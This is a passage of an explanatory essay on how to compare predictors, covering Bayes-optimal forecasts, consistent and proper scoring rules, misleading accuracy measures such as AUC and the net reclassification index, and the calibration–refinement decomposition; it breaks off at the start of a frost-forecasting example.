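# Optimal predictors and what makes one predictor better than another

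## Predictors, losses and the best possible forecast

A predictor is a rule that turns available information into a forecast of something not yet known. A weather service turns pressure readings into a chance of rain, a central bank turns price data into a forecast of next year's inflation, and a bookmaker turns past results into odds. Anyone who relies on forecasts will eventually have to choose between two predictors, and will want to know what makes one better than the other and whether a best one exists. Meteorologists, economists, statisticians and, more recently, computer scientists have all worked on this question. It is hard largely because forecasts can be wrong in different ways, and people differ in how much each kind of error matters to them.

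A predictor forecasts an outcome, y, from the information available to it, x. A loss, ℓ(a, y), measures how bad the forecast or action a is when the outcome is y, so lower is better. Suppose that cases come from a fixed source, in which every pair of x and y has a definite probability. The expected loss of a predictor is its average loss over that source. When the outcome is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, the forecast f is usually a probability between 0 and 1. The most common loss for such forecasts is the Brier loss, (f − y)², named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. A forecast of 0.7 for rain has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not.

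The Bayes-optimal predictor, p*, has a special claim to be the best. It reports the true conditional probability of the outcome given the information: p*(x) = P(y = 1 | x). Forecasts that consist of a single number make the reasons for this claim, and its limits, easier to see.

### One number, several best answers

The best forecast depends on the loss, even when the forecaster knows the exact probability of every outcome. Suppose a quantity is 0 with probability 2/3 and 9 with probability 1/3, and the forecaster must predict it with a single number, a. If the loss is the squared error, the expected loss is (2a² + (9 − a)²)/3 = a² − 6a + 27. This is lowest at the mean, a = 3, where it equals 18, compared with 27 at a = 0. If the loss is the absolute error, the expected loss for any a between 0 and 9 is (2a + 9 − a)/3 = 3 + a/3. This is lowest at the median, a = 0, where it equals 3, compared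 with 4 at a = 3.

In general, the mean minimises expected squared error (provided the variance is finite) and any median minimises expected absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation to show how misleading evaluations can be when they ignore this. The simulated daily asset value is the square of a normally distributed variable whose variance σ² changes from day to day and averages 1. A "statistician" knows each day's σ² and forecasts the true conditional mean, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. However, the pessimist has the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician. The pessimist also wins by a factor of about eighteen when the error is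 a percentage of the outcome, and the optimist wins when it is a proportion of the forecast.

The pessimist's success on absolute error comes from the choice of measure, not from skill. The statistician forecast the mean, but the median minimises expected absolute error, and the square of a normal variable is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean. If she reports 0.455σ² instead, her absolute error falls to 0.86 and she beats both rivals. Percentage error gives an odder result. The expected loss keeps falling as the forecast shrinks, so the "best" forecast of an asset's value is close to zero. Gneiting cites surveys in which between 44 and 52 per cent of responding businesses used percentage error.

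Forecasters often have to guess which feature of the distribution they are being asked for. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, points out that the American Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists what they "expect" inflation to be, which a statistician would read as a request for the mean, whereas the older Livingston survey asks only for "your forecast". Gneiting recommends that whoever requests a forecast either disclose the loss in advance or name the feature they want, such as the mean, and then use a loss that fits it.

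The technical word for this fit is consistency. A loss is consistent for the mean if, whatever the distribution of the outcome, no forecast has a lower expected loss than the mean does. Squared error is not the only such loss. By a theorem of Leonard Savage from 1971, which Gneiting restates, the losses consistent for the mean are (under mild conditions) exactly those of the form

φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a),

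where φ is a convex function, that is, one whose graph never dips below its tangents, and φ′ is its slope. Such losses go by the name of Bregman losses. One half of the theorem takes only a line. If the outcome has mean m, the expected loss of forecasting a exceeds that of forecasting m by φ(m) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(m − a). This is the height of φ at m above the tangent drawn at a, which for a convex function is never negative.

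Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Choosing φ(t) = t³, for quantities that cannot be negative, gives an asymmetric loss. Under it, a forecast of 3 has a loss of 54 if the outcome is 0 but 108 if the outcome is 6, although it misses by 3 both times. The best forecast for the values 0, 0 and 9 is still their mean, 3. The mean is also the best forecast under infinitely many other, quite different losses. Patton stresses that an asymmetric loss need not push the best forecast away from the mean, because economists have tended to assume that it must.

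### From a probability to an action

A forecaster who can report a whole probability distribution doesn't have to guess which loss the reader cares about. If the report is "0 with probability two thirds, 9 with probability one third", a reader who cares about squared error can work out that the best single forecast is 3, and a reader who cares about absolute error can work out that it is 0.

For yes-or-no outcomes the calculation is short. Someone who holds that the outcome has probability v expects the action a to cost

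v · ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − v) · ℓ(a, 0),

and should take whichever action makes this sum smallest. Statisticians call that action the Bayes act. Imagine a fruit grower who can heat an orchard overnight at a cost of 1, and who will lose 5 if frost strikes unheated trees. Heating costs 1 for certain and not heating costs 5v on average, so the grower should heat when the probability of frost exceeds 0.2. A neighbour whose heaters cost 3 should wait until it exceeds 0.6. On a forecast of 0.3 one heats and the other goes to bed, and both are right to. The Bayes act can also look unlike a forecast at all: under absolute error, the best report for an event with probability 0.7 is a flat 1.

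Now let the forecast be p*(x). Given x, any rule for choosing actions has an expected loss of the form just written, with v equal to p*(x), and the Bayes act minimizes it. Since this holds for each x, it also holds on average. The only property of ℓ the argument uses is that a best action exists. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) describes p* as optimal for every loss function at once, provided that each user converts it into the right kind of answer, which requires no further data. In this sense, a best predictor exists even if no one has chosen a loss.

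A probability determines the best action, but it cannot be recovered from that action. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) considers two cases in which the outcome has probability 0.55 and 0.95. Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best answer is "yes" in both cases, so a predictor that keeps only the "yes" discards nothing useful. But the grower with the expensive heaters would heat at 0.95 and not at 0.55, and cannot tell the two nights apart from identical answers. A predictor built for one loss may therefore be perfect for that loss and useless for another. Converting probabilities into actions also provides a way to score forecasts. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) scores a forecast by the loss that results from taking the Bayes act for it. This score is a proper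 scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss.

### What the optimal predictor leaves open

Even if p* is best for everyone, there are three obstacles to ranking predictors simply by how close they come to p*.

The best possible forecast, p*, depends on the information x that the forecaster has, so "the probability of rain tomorrow" is not a single number. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a barometer reads low on half of all days, with rain following 80 per cent of the low readings and 20 per cent of the high ones. The Bayes-optimal forecast is 0.5 every day for a forecaster without the barometer, and 0.8 or 0.2 for one who has it. Both forecasters report the true conditional probability given what they know, but the one with the barometer does better. For an event of probability p, the average Brier loss is at least p(1 − p), which is 0.25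 for the first forecaster and 0.16 for the second. If the information were good enough to settle whether it will rain, p* would always be 0 or 1 and the loss would be zero.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, then the better-informed one has an expected loss no higher than the other's. This holds for every loss that is strictly consistent for the feature being forecast, meaning that it is consistent and no other forecast does as well. The expected losses are equal only when the forecasts coincide, which can happen even if the extra information is real. For example, news that tomorrow's price will be more volatile than usual, but with the same mean, doesn't change a forecast of the mean, though it improves a forecast of the whole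 distribution.

A second obstacle is that hardly anyone knows p*. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a billion combinations, so most values of x never appear in the records, and their probabilities can't be estimated from observed frequencies. Okoroafor and colleagues add that obtaining p* is usually infeasible computationally as well as statistically, so they study predictors that only approximate its usefulness for many losses. When a forecast changes the outcome, as a forecast of a bank run may, there may not be a fixed p*.

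The optimal predictor p* does not by itself determine which of two worse predictors is better. That depends on how distance from p* is measured, and each loss gives its own measure. In an example from Patton, two forecasters have different information and both use it perfectly. The quantity to be forecast is the sum of a shift of +1 or −1 with equal chances, a crisis that subtracts 5 one time in twenty, and random noise of variance 1. One forecaster sees only the shift coming, and the other sees only the crisis. Under squared error the crisis forecaster does slightly better, with an expected loss of 2.00 against 2.19. Patton then varies the loss within a family of Bregman losses, all of them consistent for the mean. The crisis forecaster stays ahead when errors at low values weigh more heavily, but the shift forecaster wins when errors at high values weigh sufficiently more.

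Patton finds that all losses consistent for the mean are sure to give the same ranking when both forecasters use correct models, free of estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. He therefore thinks Gneiting's advice is too lenient, because naming the mean as the target is not enough. He thinks whoever runs a forecasting survey should announce the one loss that will be used to rank forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) observe in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record. Some imperfect predictors can still be compared without choosing a loss. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) identifies conditions under which one forecast beats another for every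 loss consistent for the mean, even though both may be highly imperfect.

### Three readings of "does better"

Even with the loss fixed, the claim that one predictor does better than another is ambiguous. It may mean only that the predictor had the lower average loss over a particular set of cases. That claim needs no assumptions about probability, and anyone can check it by arithmetic, but it may also mean very little. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists probabilities for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won by four games to three. From these, the average Brier loss is 0.302 for the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight and 0.295 for the Las Vegas betting odds. An imaginary Nationals fan, who gives the team between 60 and 80 per cent every time, gets 0.274. A forecaster who says 50 per cent before every game gets 0.250,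 the lowest loss of the four.

That does not show that the fan understands baseball better than the bookmakers. People usually want to know which predictor has the lower expected loss, averaged over outcomes that might have occurred as well as those that did. For a sequence of games, Choe and Ramdas take the expected difference between the two forecasters' losses before each game, given everything that has happened so far, and then average these differences. The realised difference is only an estimate of that average. Over 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019, they find at 95 per cent confidence that Vegas was better on average than FiveThirtyEight for most of the period. This does not mean that Vegas was better at every game, which is a much stronger claim and seldom believable for two unrelated forecasters.

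An expectation needs a probability distribution, and the true one is rarely known. We can instead use a particular person's distribution and ask which predictor she expects to do better. Dawid and Musio set up the theory this way from the start, with a decision-maker who calculates her expected penalty under the distribution that represents her own uncertainty. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier loss, an observer whose own probability of rain is p gives a forecast f an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (p − f)², if hearing the forecasts does not change her mind. She expects the 0.6 forecast to do better if her probability is 0.7 and the 0.9 forecast to do better if it is 0.8, and no record available before tomorrow could show either belief to be wrong.

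The same formula implies that she expects no announced number to have a lower loss than her own. But she can still think someone else is a better forecaster. If she has no barometer and believes 0.5, she expects to lose 0.25, and she can work out that a neighbour who will read the barometer before speaking should lose only 0.16. She therefore has reason to prefer the neighbour's forecast to her own before she knows what it will be.

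## Proper scoring rules

Under the Brier loss, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 can do no better, in her own expectation, than to announce 0.7. Under the absolute error, |q − y|, her best announcement is a flat 1, which costs her 0.3 on average, against 0.42 for announcing 0.7. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected absolute error of announcing q is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

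This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at q = 1 when p is above one half and at q = 0 when p is below. Over a long record, someone who rounded every probability to 0 or 1 would beat someone who announced the exact probabilities. Absolute error is still used, however. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) lists it, as "error rate", among the common ways of testing models of how people play games.

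A scoring rule is a loss S(q, y) on announced probabilities. It is proper if, whatever the true probability p, no announcement has a lower expected loss than p itself:

p S(p, 1) + (1 − p) S(p, 0) ≤ p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0) for all p and q.

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. The stricter condition matters because a rule that gives every forecast the same score is also proper. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier (1950) with being the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, and John McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of propriety. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast is best.

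It is easy to propose an improper rule by accident. One example scores a forecast of a continuous quantity by its probability density at the value that occurs, with higher scores being better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show why this rule is improper. If the quantity has a standard normal distribution, forecasting that distribution scores 0.28 on average. Spreading all the probability evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.40 on average, although the outcome falls outside that range 92 per cent of the time. The "predictive model choice criterion", which adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean, is also improper, because a forecaster can always lower that loss by claiming to be certain.

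### The three standard rules

The Brier loss is strictly proper because, when an event has probability p, the expected loss of announcing q is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p.

Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln q if the event occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 in the first case and 1.20 in the second. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is lowest only at q = p, and the logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. Unlike the Brier loss, the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when the forecast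 is 0 and the event happens.

The spherical rule assigns a loss of 1 − q/r if the event occurs and 1 − (1 − q)/r if it doesn't, where r = √(q² + (1 − q)²). If the forecast is drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (q, 1 − q), r is the arrow's length. Dividing by r rescales the arrow to length 1, so only its direction affects the loss. The expected loss is lowest when the arrow points in the same direction as the arrow for the true probabilities, (p, 1 − p). Because each arrow's coordinates sum to 1, this happens only when q = p.

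All three rules extend to events with more than two outcomes. Brier's original version adds the squared errors over all outcomes, which for two outcomes gives twice the loss (q − y)².

### Tangents to a curve

There are infinitely many proper rules, and the same kind of graph describes them all. For each announcement q, the expected loss is a straight line in the true probability p, running from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. The same graph also shows the curve H(p), the expected loss of a forecaster who announces the true probability p. If the rule is proper, no line passes below this curve, and the line for q touches it at p = q. Because the curve lies on or below every line and touches one at each point, it is concave, which means that it never rises above its tangents, and the line for q is its tangent at q.

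For the Brier loss, the curve is H(p) = p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, its height is 0.21 and its slope is −0.4. The tangent at that point equals 0.09 at p = 1, which is the Brier loss of a 0.7 forecast when it rains, and 0.49 at p = 0, which is the loss when it stays dry.

The construction also works in reverse. Take any concave curve, draw its tangent at q, and charge the forecast q the height of that tangent at whichever end of the graph matches the outcome. Since the tangent never passes below the curve, no announcement can have an expected loss below H(p), and announcing p achieves it. If φ stands for −H, which is convex, the loss is

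S(q, y) = −φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q).

This is Savage's formula for losses consistent for the mean, without the term φ(y), which depends only on the outcome. The formulas are similar because the probability of an event is the mean of an outcome coded as 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery prove the result for forecasts of any kind of outcome, from a finite list of events to a whole weather map. Under a mild condition that keeps expected losses finite where needed, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function in this way, and strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches.

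Zero-one loss is proper, but the straight segments in its curve keep it from being strictly proper. It assigns a loss of 1 when the outcome given the higher probability does not occur. The expected loss of an honest forecast p rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 1. All forecasts above 0.5 share the falling line as their tangent, so a forecast of 0.6 has the same expected loss as a forecast of 0.95.

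The picture also shows how much a wrong forecast costs. If the truth is p and the forecast is q, the extra expected loss is the vertical gap at p between the tangent drawn at q and the curve. This gap is the divergence of the rule. For the Brier loss it is (p − q)². For the logarithmic rule it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which information theorists know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

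The size of the gap depends on how sharply the curve bends. For small errors it is about half the curvature times (p − q)². A table in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) gives the curvature as 2 everywhere for the Brier loss and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic rule. A small error of a given size therefore costs the same under the Brier loss wherever it occurs, but under the logarithmic rule it costs about 25 times as much near a probability of 0.01 as near 0.5. (The curvature at p is also the weight that a rule gives to users who act when the forecast exceeds p.)

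### Agreement on the best forecast, disagreement on the rest

Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the true probability has the best expected score. When two forecasters both miss it, which of them is better can depend on the rule. Suppose the true probability is 0.1, and one forecaster says 0.01 and the other 0.25. The forecast of 0.01 has the better expected Brier score, but the worse expected logarithmic score.

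| Rule | Divergence of 0.01 from 0.1 | Divergence of 0.25 from 0.1 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0081 | 0.0225 | 0.01 |
| Spherical | 0.0046 | 0.0201 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic | 0.144 | 0.072 | 0.25 |

Over a thousand cases, the event should happen about a hundred times. Each time it does, the forecaster who said 0.01 loses 4.61 under the logarithmic rule, and the one who said 0.25 loses 1.39. In each of the other nine hundred cases, the forecaster who said 0.01 loses about 0.28 less, which is not enough to make up the difference, and the totals are 470 for the low forecaster and 398 for the high one. The ranking reverses under the Brier loss. Each time the event happens, the low forecaster loses 0.98 and the high forecaster loses 0.56, a much smaller gap, and their totals are 98.1 and 112.5.

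For yes-or-no events, the three rules disagree only when losses are added up over many cases. On a single such event they rank forecasters in the same order, because each gives a lower loss the more probability the forecaster put on what happened. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, points out that the rules can disagree even on a single event if it has three or more possible outcomes. Suppose the first of three outcomes occurs. One forecaster gave the outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gave them 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first forecaster has the lower logarithmic loss because she put more probability on the outcome that occurred. But her Brier loss, summed over the outcomes, is higher, at 0.50 against 0.45, because she put all her remaining probability on one wrong outcome.

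How often this matters in practice seems to depend on the forecasters. In an examination at Stanford University, students assign probabilities to four possible answers to each question. Over five years and 1,030 students, Bickel finds a rank correlation of 0.991 between total marks under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, where 1 would mean an identical order. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compare ten people who forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions on a website that collected the public's forecasts of world events. The rank correlation between the Brier and logarithmic orders is only 0.15. One forecaster comes third under the Brier loss and last under the logarithmic rule, because they tended to give extreme probabilities and were sometimes wrong.

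Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that ten people are too few to show how large the effect usually is. The contrast with Stanford still makes sense, because the Stanford examination is marked by the logarithmic rule. Its students therefore have a strong reason to avoid probabilities close to 0, where the two rules differ most.

### Arguments for a particular rule

Several authors have tried to single out one rule by listing properties that a good rule should have. The best-known argument for the logarithmic rule is that it is local, meaning that the loss depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. With two outcomes, every rule is local because one probability fixes the other. According to Bickel, Shuford and colleagues proved in 1966 that the logarithmic rule is the only proper local rule for three or more outcomes, up to changes of scale and outcome-dependent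 constants. José Bernardo later proved a similar result for densities and defended locality as a principle. In his view, a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability the scientist gave to a small interval around the true value.

Gneiting and Raftery find it debatable whether locality is desirable, and atmospheric scientists have argued that it is not. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who was certain of 21 has surely done better than one who was certain of 30. The logarithmic rule gives both an infinite loss, while the continuous ranked probability score gives them losses of 1 and 10. This score adds up the Brier losses of the forecasts "below 10 degrees", "below 11 degrees" and so on over every possible threshold. It is proper but not local. Whether a rule should be local thus depends on whether some wrong answers are closer to the truth than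 others. On a multiple-choice test, the wrong answers may all be equally far from the truth, and Bickel expects students to think it unfair if someone who put less probability on the right answer gets a better mark.

A second argument for the logarithmic rule comes from the theory of evidence. Suppose we think that one of two forecasters is stating the true probabilities, but we don't know which. The evidence for one over the other is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to everything that happened, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic losses. In the thousand cases above, the evidence favours 0.25 over 0.01 by a factor of more than 10³¹. But both of those forecasters are wrong. d'Eon and colleagues object more generally that the argument from likelihood assumes that one of the candidates is true, when people who compare simple models usually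 know that none of them is.

Bickel points out that a proper scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts only from people who aim to minimize their expected loss, and that a risk-averse forecaster may do better by hedging. In a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler, a risk-averse forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.9 should announce about 0.64 under the quadratic rule. Bickel finds that the distortion is minor in many situations, and that under exponential utility, a common model of risk aversion, it is smallest with the logarithmic rule.

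The case for the quadratic rule rests on symmetry. Under the logarithmic rule, forecasting 0.01 when the truth is 0.1 costs 0.144, but forecasting 0.1 when the truth is 0.01 costs only 0.071. Savage proved in 1971 that for yes-or-no events only the quadratic rule has a symmetric divergence. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten made symmetry an axiom, which he called neutrality, and proved that the quadratic rule is the only one that satisfies it. The idea is attractive when the forecasts come from two rival theories, since neither theory then starts with the advantage of being cheaper to hold if it is false. It is less attractive to anyone who thinks that calling a serious risk negligible is a worse mistake than the reverse. (A different version of neutrality, from Victor Jose in 2009, leads to the spherical rule.)

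Selten also objected to the logarithmic rule's infinite losses, because a single forecast of 0 or 1 that proves wrong makes a forecaster's average loss infinite from then on. Others see this as a merit. Merkle and Steyvers report that the rule matches the preferences of a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth, and such a gambler loses infinite utility if he stakes everything on an outcome that does not occur.

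d'Eon and colleagues start from a different problem. An experimenter has watched many people make the same choice and wants to compare a model's predicted distribution, f, with the observed frequencies, g. Two of their axioms concern the ranking of predictions. If one prediction is at least as close as another to the target on every option, never overshoots it, and is strictly closer on some option, it should have the lower loss. This should hold when the target is the observed distribution, and it should hold in expectation when the target is the true one. Three further axioms make the number itself meaningful. The loss should depend on the data only through the frequencies, it should fall when the frequencies move towards a fixed prediction, and it should be zero when the prediction matches them exactly.

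The losses that they propose, "diagonal bounded Bregman divergences", take the form

Σ [b(gₐ) − b(fₐ) − b′(fₐ)(gₐ − fₐ)],

where the sum runs over the options a, and b is a strictly convex function with a continuous, bounded slope. Choosing b(t) = t² gives the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies, which the paper recommends. The bound on the slope excludes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a reason that one example makes plain. Suppose that 1, 19 and 80 people out of a hundred choose three options. One model predicts frequencies of 0, 1 and 0, and another predicts 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The second is almost exactly right, but both have an infinite divergence because both gave the first option no chance. Their squared differences add up to 1.30 and 0.0002.

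d'Eon and colleagues prove that every loss in this family satisfies all five axioms. They do not prove that no other loss does, and they leave the choice within the family open. They do prove that no scoring rule can satisfy all five if it scores each observation separately and then averages. Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of players will defect. If 6 out of 10 defect, its average Brier loss is 0.24. If 9 out of 10 defect, the loss falls to 0.18, although the prediction has become worse. The outcomes have simply become less varied, and so easier to score well on.

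This is a reason to be careful when comparing losses across different sets of data, but it doesn't undermine using a scoring rule to compare two predictors on the same data, because the average Brier loss and the squared distance then differ by the same amount for both. The new axioms therefore narrow the choice less than they seem to, and they apply only where many observations share the same conditions.

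Merkle and Steyvers recommend choosing the rule to suit the user. They use a family of rules whose curvature at t is proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier loss, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic rule. When both are positive, α/(α + β) represents the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The fruit grower who heats when the chance of frost exceeds 0.2 could use α = 1 and β = 4. Larger values in the same proportion concentrate the rule around that threshold, but the rule then barely distinguishes between forecasts far from it. With α = 30 and β = 90, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.85 have practically the same loss, although the rule is still technically strictly proper.

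### Measures that can reward a worse predictor

Many popular measures of predictive success are not averages of a proper rule, and some can make a worse predictor look better. Even a small adjustment to a proper rule can have this effect. For example, meteorologists often report a skill score, the share of a reference forecast's loss that a forecaster has eliminated. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single day is a 0.1 chance of rain, and the forecaster believes the chance is 0.5. The reference's Brier loss is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it stays dry. Dividing by these losses makes an error on a dry day count 81 times as much as an equal error on a rainy day, so she maximises her expected skill score by announcing about 0.012. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the distortion fades when the score divides one long-run average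 loss by another.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is a standard measure in medicine and machine learning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so AUC doesn't measure calibration, which requires, for example, that the event happen in 20 per cent of the cases given a forecast of 0.2. The forecaster with the barometer says 0.8 when it reads low and 0.2 otherwise, and these are the correct probabilities. Her AUC is 0.8 and her Brier loss is 0.16. If she said 0.02 and 0.01 instead, her AUC would still be 0.8, but her Brier loss would rise to 0.48. Someone without a barometer who says 0.5 every day has a Brier loss of 0.25, even though their AUC is only 0.5.

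The classical Gini index is the average difference between two randomly chosen forecasts, divided by twice their mean. It measures only how spread out the forecasts are and does not depend on the outcomes. The forecaster with the barometer has a Gini index of 0.3. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 has an index of 0.4 and a Brier loss of 0.41. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, conclude that the index makes sense only for calibrated predictors. They show that even then, it can rank two predictors differently than squared error does.

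The area between the concentration and Lorenz curves (ABC) is an actuarial measure designed to detect poor calibration. Both curves order insurance contracts from the lowest predicted cost to the highest. For each fraction of the contracts, starting from the lowest, the Lorenz curve shows their share of the total predicted cost, and the concentration curve shows their share of the total true expected cost. For a calibrated predictor the curves coincide, so the area is zero. But the area can also be zero for a miscalibrated predictor, because the curves can cross and the positive area on one side of the crossing can cancel the negative area on the other.

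Delong and Wüthrich construct such a case. The true expected cost Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One predictor is slightly too cautious and reports 0.05 + 0.9Z. The other reports Z + 0.07 cos(2πZ), which is too high for the cheapest and most expensive contracts and too low for those in the middle. The first predictor has an ABC of 0.017, and the second has an ABC of exactly zero, which looks like perfect calibration. But the mean squared distance from the true cost is 0.00083 for the first and 0.00245 for the second, almost three times as much. Squaring the gap between the curves before measuring the area prevents the cancellation, but in this example it still ranks the less accurate predictor first.

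They argue that these measures are flawed because they weight errors in a way that depends on the predictor's own forecasts, so the weights differ from one predictor to another. David Hand had earlier made the same criticism of AUC. In another example, they weight each squared error by the rank of the forecast, from 0 for the predictor's lowest forecast to 1 for its highest. The outcomes again have mean Z, and variance 4Z. The perfect predictor, Z, has a weighted loss of 1.33. The predictor 1 − Z, which gets the order exactly backwards, has a lower weighted loss of 0.83, because it gives its low forecasts, and so its low weights, to the cases that vary most.

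The net reclassification improvement (NRI) has probably misled more people. Since 2008, medical researchers have used it to decide whether a new marker, such as a blood test, improves a model of patients' risk. The category-free NRI is the sum of two differences. For patients who later had the event, the difference is the proportion whose predicted risk went up minus the proportion whose risk went down. For patients who did not, it is the proportion whose risk went down minus the proportion whose risk went up. The NRI counts the direction of each change and ignores its size.

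A model can therefore beat the true risks on the NRI. Suppose half of all patients have a risk of 0.05 and half a risk of 0.15, and the old model predicts these risks correctly. A new model, with no new information, assigns them 0.01 and 0.5 instead. Of the patients who have the event, 75 per cent belong to the high-risk half, so the first difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Of the others, 53 per cent belong to the low-risk half, which adds 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. The NRI is 0.56 in favour of the new model, even though it more than triples the predicted risk for half the patients. Hilden and Gerds (2013), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, found the same effect in a simulation, where adjustments that used no new measurements appeared to improve the model that had generated the data.

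Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, tested how the NRI performs when models are evaluated on fresh data, as good practice recommends. They simulated a population of 10,000 people followed for ten years for heart disease and strokes. Each person had a baseline risk score and five markers, of which one was informative and four were pure noise. The team fitted models to 419 randomly chosen people and evaluated them on the remaining 9,581. Adding the four noise markers made the predictions worse and lowered AUC by 0.012, but the NRI was positive, at 0.129, with a p-value below 0.001. They then repeated the exercise 100 times with new random splits. The category-free NRI showed a statistically significant improvement in 62 per cent of the repeats, and a version with two risk categories did so in 82 per cent, while AUC did so in none.

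AUC succeeds here despite failing with the barometer because AUC and the NRI have different faults. AUC cannot distinguish the true probabilities from a distortion that keeps them in the same order, but no distortion can have a higher AUC than the true probabilities, whereas the NRI can be higher for a distortion. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) likewise say in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that poor calibration alone can produce a large NRI but not a large improvement in AUC or in the Brier loss.

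*Net risk reclassification p values* (Janes, Li and Pepe, 2014) found that, with smaller test sets of 420 or 840 people, the NRI gave false positives for useless markers in 19 to 34 per cent of trials. The likelihood-ratio test, which compares the logarithmic losses of the two fitted models, did so in about 5 per cent, the intended rate. The paper called for scientific reports to stop using NRI p-values.

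## Calibration and refinement

A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability she gives, the event happens with that frequency. For example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she says 0.3 and on 60 per cent of the days for which she says 0.6. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, say that users can accept such forecasts at face value. The arithmetic is the same whether the frequencies come from a finite record, the limit of an endless one, or the beliefs of an observer who is comparing forecasters.

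A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100 per cent on odd days and 0 per cent on even days. Another says 50 per cent every day. Over any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier loss of 0 and the second a Brier loss of 0.25. DeGroot and Fienberg similarly point out that a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows that frequency.

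A third forecaster says 75 per cent on odd days and 25 per cent on even days. She is not calibrated, because it always rains when she says 75 per cent. Her Brier loss is 0.0625, a quarter of the loss of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50 per cent.

### Sorting and labelling

Foster and Hart explain these results by dividing a forecaster's work into two tasks. She sorts the days into bins, and she labels each bin with a different number, which is her forecast for every day in that bin. The forecaster who says 75 and 25 per cent sorts the days perfectly but labels the bins badly, while the one who always says 50 per cent puts every day into a single bin and labels it correctly.

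The Brier loss splits into one part for each task. Take a bin with the label v, in which it rained with frequency r. The average Brier loss in that bin is

r(1 − v)² + (1 − r)v² = (v − r)² + r(1 − r).

Averaging both sides over all the days gives

Brier loss = calibration error + refinement score.

The calibration error is the average of (v − r)², the squared gap between a bin's label v and its frequency r. The refinement score is the average of r(1 − r), which is small when most days in each bin have the same outcome. It is also the lowest loss the forecaster could have had with the same bins, achieved by labelling each bin with its true frequency.

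Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of frost on a hundred nights and uses only three numbers.

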